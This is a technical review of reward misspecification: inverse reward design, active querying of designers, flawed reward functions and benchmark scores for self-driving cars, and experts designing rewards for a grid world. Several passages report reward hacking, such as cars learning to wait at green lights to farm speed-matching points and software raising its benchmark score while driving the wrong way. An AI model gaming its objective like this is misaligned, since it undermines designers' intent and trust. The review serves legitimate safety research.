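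In two versions, the robot could recognise each type of terrain. One tested side effects and had a separate feature for lava, which was always zero in training. The other tested reward hacking with two sensors, each of which reported dirt, grass or target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps one reported lava as grass and the other reported it as a target. A reward function that relies on the first sensor produces the same training behaviour as one that relies on the second, so the posterior gives them equal probability. The cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors report.

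Two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a bell-curve distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation version, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to these rewards, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. In the classifier version, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigned the rewards to those labels.

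The paper plots the results as bars and does not give exact percentages. The axis runs to 40 per cent of runs for the versions with indicators and to 80 per cent for the versions without them.

| Version | Literal robot | Robot using inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects, with a lava feature | Often drives onto lava | Touches lava less often |
| Two sensors | Often goes to lava that looks like a target | Touches lava less often |
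| 50 raw features | Often drives onto lava | Touches lava less often, much as in the versions with indicators |
| Classifier labels | Worse than with raw features | Worse than with raw features |

The result with raw features is the most interesting because the designer had forgotten lava and the robot had no label for it. Lava still produced unusual combinations of the 50 numbers. Some weights that fitted the training behaviour heavily penalised those combinations, so the worst-case planner avoided places where they occurred.

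Classifier labels caused trouble for both robots. A classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target has to label lava as one of the three. If it chose at random on a map with five lava cells out of 100, there would be an 87 per cent chance that it labelled at least one of them a target, which would give the literal robot good reason to go there. The robot using inverse reward design faced a harder inference. The proxy depended on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw numbers, but the robot had to find a weighted sum of those numbers that would reproduce the same behaviour, and also work out how far the weights could vary.

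These experiments show that the inference works as intended, but they don't show how useful the robot is. They measure only contact with lava, so a robot that never moves would get a perfect score. The researchers also chose their planner in a pilot on the two versions with indicators, which may make the results on those versions look slightly better. No person designed a reward function in any run, and in the versions with indicators, the researchers picked the proxy at random.

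### Where the inference can go wrong

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things. In the example above, if the unknown terrain is worth 10 points, the robot gives up 14 points by taking the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using a giant pot of gold as their example, and expect the key to solving it will be asking the designer follow-up questions.

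*Risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, an independent project, compared a cautious planner with one that used average rewards on a 12 by 12 grid. While the true reward was still uncertain, the cautious planner earned less, though its returns under the sampled weights varied less. Once the reward was known, both planners did equally well. Caution therefore lowered returns only while the reward was uncertain, which is also when it can help. Whether it's worth the lower returns depends on how bad the outcomes it guards against are.

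The prior also has to include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of those values could express what the designer wants, in which case inference could not find it. The 50 raw features worked because lava looked different from dirt in at least some of them. If lava and dirt gave identical readings, every set of weights would score them the same, so the robot would detect no uncertainty and would drive across the lava. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described related experiments on when a robot should obey a person, in which a robot that lacked important features could end up "confidently wrong".

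The designer model also assumes that mistakes are less likely the more they harm behaviour in training, and that they have no tendency towards one direction. Real designers may consistently err in one direction, such as by always setting penalties too low. The paper leaves models of biased errors and studies with human designers to future work.

Some reward designers are now language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which studies the reward functions they write and revise, suggests that stronger methods will widen the gap between a high score and natural-looking behaviour unless the objective includes naturalness. That would be an error in a consistent direction, which the 2017 model doesn't allow for.

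A supervisor can also be mistaken about how the world works. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, imagine a supervisor who confuses two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. They prove that in such a case there may be no reward function that produces the wanted outcome in both the world the supervisor imagines and the real one. They conclude that this result rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for a single true reward.

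The example doesn't fully support the conclusion. The robot can't act after pressing a switch, and their setup assigns rewards to actions in states, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a particular switch. If the supervisor could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work in both worlds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign rewards to states, so this particular example doesn't affect their method.

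Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran a simplified version of inverse reward design on five kinds of grid world in which the human had a slightly wrong map. The robot almost always did something the human wanted it to avoid or missed something the human wanted. It violated about one to six expectations per problem on average, depending on the map. But the simplified version gave a fixed high reward to states that every good plan visited and a negative reward to states that no good plan visited, instead of computing a posterior over reward functions. The test is therefore weak evidence about how a robot would behave if it were uncertain about the reward and planned for the worst.

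The most serious difficulty is deciding what the training environment was. Suppose someone applies inverse reward design to CoastRunners and uses the game itself as the training environment M. Circling the lagoon earns the most proxy reward in M, so φ̃ describes circling, and the robot infers that the designers probably wanted it to circle. The method helps only if M is the environment the designers had in mind, a race without the lagoon.

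Hadfield-Menell discussed both readings of M on AXRP. On the literal reading, M is the environment where engineers tested the robot and revised its reward function until it behaved well. A company that makes household robots might build a warehouse full of mock living rooms, which would give it an exact record of what it tested. On the other reading, M is what the designer imagines, and the robot has to estimate it. The literal reading is much easier to apply, but it requires the engineers to have watched the robot and corrected any bad behavior they saw. The model also ignores that designers choose their test environments, often to bring out what they think is important.

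Designers who test in several places can write a separate reward function for each one, which is easier than finding one function that works everywhere. A later extension of the method combines these functions into a single posterior, so a map with lava can supply information that the other maps lack.

Even when M is known, computation limits the method because inference requires solving planning problems repeatedly. This is manageable in a small grid world but much harder in a realistic environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped approximate planners would help.

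### Work on the same problem in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robots and reinforcement learning still faces the lava problem, but often handles it in other ways. *GIFT* (2026) describes the problem in reward functions that a robot learns from people. A function learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush may give arbitrary values to situations involving modelling clay, even if the two objects have the same role in the task.

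*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also starts from an imperfect proxy. It has the system learn less from a reward wherever the proxy is likely to be very wrong, instead of inferring the true reward. Like worst-case planning, this makes the system cautious where the reward is doubtful, but the designer doesn't have to specify a training environment.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, reject the assumption that the written reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour. It doesn't hold in the reward-hacking benchmarks they use, nor did it in CoastRunners. Their method trains a system on the written reward, then collects preferences between that system's runs and those of a reference policy, such as a simple hand-written one. A neural network learns from these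 preferences a correction to add to the written reward.

The training discourages corrections where the proxy already agrees with the preference. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one. In the boat race, the method would compare a run in the lagoon with an ordinary race and take away the points for circling. The designers didn't think of this comparison, but the method finds it by first letting the system exploit the proxy.

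On the benchmarks, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. The preferences came from a simulated judge that followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the experiments don't test how well the method works with the inconsistencies of real people. Someone also has to run the flawed system and see the bad behaviour, which is harmless in a video game but could be dangerous with a physical robot near lava.

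## Choosing the next question to put to the designer

A robot that tracks which reward functions are still plausible can also work out which question would narrow them down fastest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to keep a robot from avoiding everything unfamiliar. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into a method. Its program shows the designer a small set of candidate reward functions for a known training environment, and the behaviour each one produces. The designer picks the best one, and the program updates its posterior and chooses the next set.

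### Asking about second-best behaviour

In the paper's example, Alice is writing a reward function for a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye (an overnight flight). Her first attempt counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight. She then adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, and the program picks a $7 nonstop flight. She thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten about red-eyes.

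Suppose the training environment offers three flights. The table shows their scores under two candidate reward functions, both of which subtract 1 point per dollar and 5 per stop.

| Flight | Stops | Red-eye | Score if red-eyes don't matter | Score if a red-eye subtracts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Yes | −11 | −14 |
| $7 | 0 | Yes | −7 | −10 |
| $8 | 1 | No | −13 | −13 |

Both candidates rank the $7 flight above the other two, so both fit everything Alice has shown so far. But they would lead to different bookings if a later choice were between a $9 nonstop red-eye and an $11 nonstop daytime flight. The candidate that ignores red-eyes ranks the $9 flight higher, and the one that penalises them ranks the $11 flight higher.

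In the table, the candidates differ only in whether they rank the $6 flight above the $8 flight. Alice's finished reward function can't settle this, because it shows only which flight she wants most. So the program offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One counts only the price and leads to buying the $6 flight. The other also subtracts 3 for a red-eye and leads to buying the $8 flight. Neither does what Alice wants, but to choose one she has to compare the two flights.

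The program interprets Alice's choice with the designer model from inverse reward design. The normalizing constant is now easy to compute, because it sums over only the reward functions on offer. With β = 1, Alice picks the function that buys the $8 flight with probability 12 per cent if red-eyes don't matter to her and 73 per cent if they subtract 3 from her reward. If the two candidates started out equally likely and she picks that function, the probability of the candidate that penalises red-eyes rises to 86 per cent.

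Mindermann and colleagues plan with the average of the remaining reward functions. Alice's answer raises the average red-eye penalty from 1.5 to about 2.6, so the program switches from the $9 red-eye to the $11 daytime flight.

### Information gain

The program has to choose its question before it knows the answer, so it scores each possible question by expected information gain:

I = H(a) − average over w of H(a | w),

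where a is the answer and w a set of weights that is still plausible. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. H(a) is the program's uncertainty about what Alice will answer. The part after the minus sign is how unsure Alice herself would be. A good question is one that the program can't predict and Alice finds easy.

For the two candidates above, the three possible comparisons score as follows.

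| Question | Chance of choosing the dearer flight if red-eyes don't matter | Chance if a red-eye subtracts 3 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 or $7? | 98% | 98% | 0 bits |
| $7 or $8? | 0.2% | 5% | 0.02 bits |
| $6 or $8? | 12% | 73% | 0.30 bits |

If Alice never made mistakes, the question about the $6 and $8 flights would give one bit of information and the other two would give none.

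*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a program can choose useless questions when it ignores the human's uncertainty. A popular rule called volume removal favours questions that are expected to eliminate as much of the space of weights as possible. The paper proves that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score under this rule, because the program can't predict which copy the person will pick, even though the answer reveals nothing about the weights. Information gain gives this question a score of zero. Volume removal can also choose questions that are nearly as useless, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

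They compared the two rules with 15 people in simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule and found the information-gain questions easier. In the simulated tasks, people also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Always asking the most informative next question, without planning further ahead, is guaranteed by a theorem to gather at least 63 per cent as much information as the best list of questions of the same length. The program can also assign each question a cost and stop when no remaining question is worth its cost.

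### Results in unseen environments

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on two tasks with a simulated designer. In one, the program chose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, it moved around a 10 by 10 grid containing 20 hot or cold objects. The program asked 20 questions about a single training environment and then planned in 100 new environments. The researchers measured regret, which is how far the true return falls short of the best possible.

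Small sets of candidates, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Larger sets did better on the first question because they gave the designer more behaviours to choose from. After the designer has identified the best behaviour, large sets mostly confirm that choice, while small sets show how the designer ranks the rest. A full ranking of five behaviours gives more information than the best choice alone, because it has 120 possible outcomes instead of five.

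Choosing the sets by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew with each question. The program built each set by adding one reward function at a time from a pool of 100, which worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets and took less computation. In another version, the designer adjusted a few weights while the program held the others fixed. This worked even with one adjustable weight per question.

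The most worrying result came from a test in which the true reward also depended on products of features. When the program wrongly assumed a weighted sum of features, the questions made it confident in a wrong answer, because its posterior narrowed while its regret stayed high. When its candidate reward functions included the products, it could find a good one even though every question still used weighted sums.

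These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the simulated designer made mistakes in exactly the way the program assumed. Mindermann and colleagues left testing with real people for later work.

### One reward function per environment

Designers often fix a reward function in one environment and break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, avoid this by asking for a separate function for each training environment. They treat each function w̃ᵢ as independent evidence from its own environment Mᵢ and multiply:

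P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ).

Unlike an average of the functions, this ignores any weight that had no effect on its own map.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people designing rewards for a grid world and 60 designing them for a robot arm that moves near a person and a vase. Everyone used sliders to write a separate function for each environment and a single function for all of them. On average, writing separate functions took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. People also rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. Applying the same Bayesian inference to the single function lowered its regret, but the separate functions still did better, so the inference explains only part of the benefit.

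In follow-up experiments that varied the difficulty and number of the maps, the advantage fell to 25.7 per cent less time and 43.6 per cent less regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five on every map, each small problem involved as many trade-offs as the whole problem.

People finished faster on easy maps, where many reward functions produced the desired route. But the functions they wrote for these maps generalized less well, since such maps rule out few reward functions.

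The researchers showed every participant the desired route, so the studies tested only whether people could write a reward function that produced it. A real designer also has to decide which route is best, and may not decide consistently across maps.

### Searching for environments where the reward fails

With either method, someone still has to choose the environments. If a car's reward function fails only in unusual traffic, questions about ordinary traffic may never expose the fault. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the program propose the next environment.

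The designer first writes a reward function for the current environments. The program then takes 500 plausible sets of weights, works out how the car would drive under each one in 64 candidate environments, and proposes the environment with the highest expected information gain. Plausible reward functions lead to different driving there, so the car has a good chance of driving badly under the current one. The designer watches the result and revises the function, and the program treats the revision as new evidence.

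He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car merging into the left lane, with a reward made of six features such as speed and closeness to other cars. They created 274,000 environments for development and 91,000 for deployment by moving two other cars and two traffic cones. With a simulated designer, the method led to lower regret than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones.

They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards. There was no true reward function to compare these designs with, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding, speeding or leaving the road. The reward functions the experts wrote with the program's help led to the fewest violations in the deployment environments.

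The seven rules alone would have missed some of the most useful environments. In several that the experts rated as strong edge cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any rule, but a person watching could see that it was driving badly.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment and a pair of trajectories together. It samples candidate reward functions, plans the best trajectory for each, and looks for the environment and pair with the highest information gain. In a study with 25 people, six questions per task produced rewards whose median correlation with the intended reward was 0.97 for a robot arm and 0.78 for a delivery robot. Random trajectories in random environments gave 0.75 and 0.57, but the difference for the robot arm was not statistically significant.

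Choosing comparisons carefully doesn't always work better than choosing them at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on comparisons between their own answers. Careful selection barely changed how often a judge preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The selection rule took the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, and then the pairs of answers that the model already scored furthest apart. The model can mostly predict the outcomes of those pairs, so this rule differs from information gain, and the experiment is only weak evidence against using information gain.

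### Features and environments outside the model

Choosing the questions doesn't solve the lava problem. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method still can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. The information gain about that weight is always zero, so the program has no basis for selecting a question about it.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for programs that choose where to ask for a demonstration. It bounds the loss in a new environment by the sum of two terms, the first of which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it.

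Choosing questions well still helps within that limit. On a set of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in well-chosen mazes worked as well as 100 spread evenly across the set. The program often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same.

He and Dragan's program has the same limit, since it can only propose arrangements of two cars and two cones on a dry road. They say the method works best when the development environments include every scenario the car will meet in deployment.

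A designer can also pay too little attention to a feature that is already on the program's list. Merker and colleagues have a robot identify features that a person neglected while demonstrating a task, discard what the demonstrations seemed to show about them, and ask comparison questions instead. In simulation, this scored 13.0 per cent higher after five questions than choosing questions by standard information gain. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to focus on improved the learned reward further. But in some simulations, continuing to direct attention to a single feature eventually made the reward worse, because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

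A feature missing from the list is harder to deal with. Suppose Alice also cares which airport she flies from, but the program's only features are price, stops and red-eyes. Her answers could leave almost no uncertainty about all three weights. Under the stopping rule of Bıyık and colleagues, the program would then ask no more questions, and it might still book a flight from the wrong airport.

If Alice notices the omission, she can add the missing feature without starting again, using a method that Jerry He and Anca Dragan describe. The program calculates the new feature's totals for every reward function she has already written, then recomputes the posterior from all of them.

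## Published reward functions for self-driving cars

Reward functions for self-driving cars are typically weighted sums of quantities such as progress, speed and collisions (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained driving software this way. They worked out ten of the reward functions in detail, mostly by writing to the papers' authors.

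"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" presents eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the function is faulty: it rewards a style of driving instead of a result, ranks two drives in an order that people reject, tolerates too much risk, or has a loophole that trained software exploits. Failing any of the other four is a warning sign: an outcome that matters is missing, two terms measure the same outcome, the designer tuned the function by trial and error, or the published description leaves out part of the problem, such as the discount factor. The checks on ranking and risk need only arithmetic, so a designer can run them before training anything.

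### Staying parked or crashing halfway

The ranking check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. A collision appears to be impossible in one of the ten papers. Seven of the other nine reward functions give the crash the higher return.

| Driving task | Points subtracted for a collision | Return for crashing halfway | Return for staying parked | Return for arriving |
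|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, rewarded for progress (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City, rewarded for speed (2018) | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game (2018) | None | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway (2019) | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City, rewarded for distance from other cars (2020) | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City, rewarded for matching a target speed (2020) | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
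| Junction (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd of pedestrians (2019) | 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

These figures are undiscounted estimates. Where a paper gave no route length, Knox and colleagues usually assumed one kilometre. The crash return in the last row follows from the reward formula they print. Their appendix gives −515.71 instead, which doesn't fit the rest of their calculation.

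In six of the seven failures, a car that crashes halfway earns between 47 and 50 per cent of the return for arriving. It loses the points for the half of the route it never drives, and almost nothing for the crash itself. The function that rewards a target speed gives up to one point every tenth of a second and subtracts one point for a collision, so a collision cancels out a tenth of a second of good driving. The 2017 function gives one point per metre. For wrecking the car, it subtracts the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, plus two points if the car leaves its lane.

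The racing function's designers presented the task as a video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Excluding it leaves six failures among eight functions.

### How much risk a function accepts

The junction and crowd functions pass the check, but this shows only that a crash scores below parking. If arriving has a return of 10 and parking has a return of 0, a crash return of −0.1 passes the check, and so does −1,000,000. Like the checks on the delivery robot's vase, this one bounds the penalty on only one side.

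To find out whether the penalty is large enough, Knox and colleagues compare parking with a gamble, in which the car arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which the gamble and parking have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrive) − G(crash)).

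In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −50 for crashing. This function ranks the three outcomes correctly. Its indifference point is a 5/6 probability of arriving, so it ranks driving above parking for any car that arrives more often than that. A car that crashes on every tenth trip has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, compared with 0 for parking.

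A distance is easier to judge than a probability. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each crash and also drives half a route on the trip that ends in the crash. The distance per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

With p = 5/6 and a route of 10 km, this is 5.5 × 10, or one collision every 55 km.

The junction function has an indifference point of 0.83 on a route of about 20 metres, which is equivalent to accepting one collision every 110 metres. The crowd function has an indifference point of 0.96, but each trip is only 40 metres long, so this is equivalent to accepting one collision per kilometre.

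Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimates for human drivers in the United States. Even the strictest of the nine functions, the crowd function, allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. The human figures are rough and come from police reports, which miss many minor collisions, but this is unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference.

These results imply that the drunk teenager has a collision about every 2,000 km. To require at least that level of safety on a 10 km route, where arriving earns 10 points and parking earns 0, a designer would have to set the crash return at −1,995 or lower.

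A designer who can't name an acceptable crash rate can still compare gambles. If they prefer parking to a trip with a 1-in-200 chance of crashing, the crash return must be below −1,990. If they prefer a trip with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing to parking, the crash return must be above −9,999,990. The two answers bound the penalty from both sides. Each is an ordinary pairwise check, except that it compares average feature totals instead of the totals for a single drive. *Value Alignment Verification* uses lotteries to measure a robot's rewards in the same way.

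### Rewards for a style of driving

Of the 19 papers, 13 included shaping rewards, which encourage behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good driving. These rewards included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for straying from the middle of the lane, changing lanes or having the turn signal on. Knox and colleagues point out that it is easy to think of cases where shaping rewards discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give a pedestrian more room.

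Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem, but a fixed penalty for each lane change doesn't cancel out, because a car that moves over and back is penalized twice. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaping, and none of those separated it from the true reward or gave a reason to think that it left the best policy unchanged. The designers of the racing function did notice that, as a side effect, their cars stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line.

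A reward function can also leave out an outcome that matters. If it ignores passengers' comfort, for example, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Adding a term for an outcome doesn't always solve the problem, because the term may measure the wrong thing. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress as the share of the route completed. One car might always stop halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would rather have the second car as a taxi, but both average 50 per cent, so no weight on this measure can distinguish them.

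Overlapping terms cause a different problem. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the function counts the same dent twice.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. Each group wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, and changed the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably.

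This could explain why so many functions rank a crash above parking. The designers judged the functions by watching trained cars, and a car can drive acceptably in a simulator even if its reward function barely penalises crashes. Knox and colleagues think this process probably caught the most obvious loopholes. But like Muslimani and colleagues, they worry that the resulting function may suit only the training setup used during tuning. Later experiments tested this possibility in a small grid world.

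They accept trial and error for tuning shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, and for revising the true reward after a trained car's behaviour has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is.

To reduce the need for tuning, they suggest measuring every outcome in money. Some of these prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure it uses to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost.

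### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from moving?

One objection to these checks is that a car in training crashes often, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to drive. Suppose the return is 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −1,995 for crashing. A car that crashes on one trip in 100 has an expected return of 9.9 − 19.95, or about −10. It would do better to stay parked, but then it would get no practice driving.

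Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from software that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, they argue, the true reward should describe the task and not depend on how well the car currently drives. This seems right in principle, but they left it to later work to show that cars can learn this way.

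*DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars trained with a penalty for collisions and no reward for driving learned to move at close to zero speed. This only weakly supports the objection, because parking and arriving both return zero under such a function, so driving gains the car nothing however small the penalty is.

### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give the car one point for each per cent of the route it completes, and fewer if it is breaking a lesser rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive and subtracts one point. They kept this penalty small so that an inexperienced car wouldn't lose points by setting off.

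Crashing halfway therefore returns 50 − 1 = 49, and staying parked returns 0. Matching the drunk teenager's safety on a 2 km route would require a penalty of about 100,000 points.

In defence of Jaeger and colleagues' reward function, only a complete route with no violations earns all 100 points, so a perfect driver gets the highest return. But the small penalty matters when a car can't drive perfectly and some risk is unavoidable. It also makes the number of points lost in a crash depend on where the crash happens. A crash at the start of the route loses the car about 100 points, while one with 1 per cent of the route left loses it two.

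They chose this design partly because of problems with Roach, an older shaped reward that gives a car points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a waiting car earns points. Some cars learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Knox and colleagues suggest confirming a loophole like this by changing the observed drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then checking which version has the higher return.

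When Jaeger and colleagues trained cars on the Roach reward with larger batches of data, the cars learned not to drive on many routes, because standing still earned good scores for position and direction. Larger batches improved the driving when they used the simpler reward. Shaping can thus cause the same failure to drive that, according to the objection, large penalties cause.

Reward shaping remains common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists heading alignment and smooth steering among common rewards, and *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the lane centre.

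The reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) passes the ordering check but probably not the risk check. It gives one point for reaching a goal. For a collision, it subtracts between 0 and 3 points and a further amount that grows with speed. If each drive has one goal and the smaller terms are negligible, three successful drives offset one low-speed crash even at the strictest setting.

### Benchmark scores as training targets

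Researchers now also train driving software to maximise benchmark scores, so these scores need the same checks. On the leaderboard for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor between 0 and 1. A parked car scores zero, the lowest possible score, so a score of this form can't rank parking above a crash.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, found another flaw in version 2.0 of the leaderboard, which multiplied the score by a penalty factor for each violation. Suppose a car commits one violation per kilometre on a 10 km route, and each multiplies its score by 0.6. The car gets a higher score by stopping early, since it scores 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 if it stops after 2 km and 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6, if it finishes.

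*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains that version 2.1 changed the penalty to encourage cars to finish. *Safety2Drive* (2025) gives a formula that divides the completion percentage by one plus a weighted count of violations, with a weight of 0.7 for hitting another vehicle. On a 10 km route with one such collision per kilometre, a car scores 20/2.4 = 8.3 if it stops after 2 km and 100/8 = 12.5 if it finishes. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1, so a car that hits one halfway and stops there scores 50/2 = 25, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

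The original score of NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests four-second driving plans on recorded scenes, passes the ordering check. Hitting another road user makes the whole score zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of progress (weight 5), time to collision (5) and comfort (2). A car that stands still on a clear road loses only the points for progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58. A perfect plan scores 1, so the indifference point is also 7/12. Over many such scenes, software that crashes in five out of every 12 and drives perfectly in the rest has the same average score as software that never moves.

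The score also gives no weight to driving in the right direction. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical on everything the score measures. In each pair, one plan followed the correct lane and the other went the wrong way, by an average of 8.8 metres. The mean difference in score was 0.00002.

They then looked at software that other researchers had trained to raise this score. One system's score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with the driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another system improved on both measures. When two behaviors get the same score, the rest of the training determines which one the software learns.

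The gains could also depend on the simulator. Training raised the first system's score on a set of difficult scenes from 0.580 to 0.798 when a simulated controller steered the car along its plan, but lowered it from 0.688 to 0.452 when the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

NAVSIM's extended score adds terms for driving direction and lane keeping. The lane-keeping rule fails a car that is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped vehicle. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the extended score agreed with human preferences on only 41.4 per cent of 1,166 pairs of drives. This is weak evidence about ordinary driving, because the study picked pairs on which the score was likely to be wrong and a single annotator judged them all.

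In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed the pairs with no clear preference, leaving 862, and the score's agreement rose to 56.5 per cent. They then trained a vision-language model to decide which of the score's rules should apply in each scene. For example, it can ignore the lane-keeping rule when a car has to pass an obstacle. This raised agreement to 82.8 per cent. They haven't yet trained driving software to maximise the new score, so it is unclear whether the score has loopholes of its own.

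## Experts designing a reward for a small grid world

The papers on self-driving cars show which reward functions their designers chose, but not how they chose them. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning design a reward function for a very small grid-world task. The function has only four numbers and the goal is known, so the researchers could work out which behaviour each submitted function favoured. Of the 30 people, 16 submitted a function that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid.

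They also surveyed 24 practitioners about the reward function each had designed most recently. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error. Eighteen said they evaluated it by watching the trained system's behaviour, and only two said they scored example trajectories, which is what a pairwise check involves.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

In the task, called Hungry Thirsty, a simulated agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid for 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and eating prevents hunger for just one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but thirst returns with 10 per cent probability on each later step.

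The goal is to be not hungry for as many steps as possible. The best policy is to go to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise.

A reward function for this task gives one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. A participant identified as P25 submitted these four:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Written as a list, in the order hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither, this is (−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0).

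Participants had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. They trained agents as they went, thought aloud, and submitted their best combination at the end. On average, each person tried 4.1 different reward functions. The goal can be written directly as the reward function (0, 0, 1, 1), and every algorithm on offer could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards.

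### Valid nearby, invalid far away

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted function with value iteration, which computes a policy from the rules of the task instead of learning it by trial and error. They called the function valid for a layout if the resulting policy avoided hunger for as many steps as the best policy under (0, 0, 1, 1).

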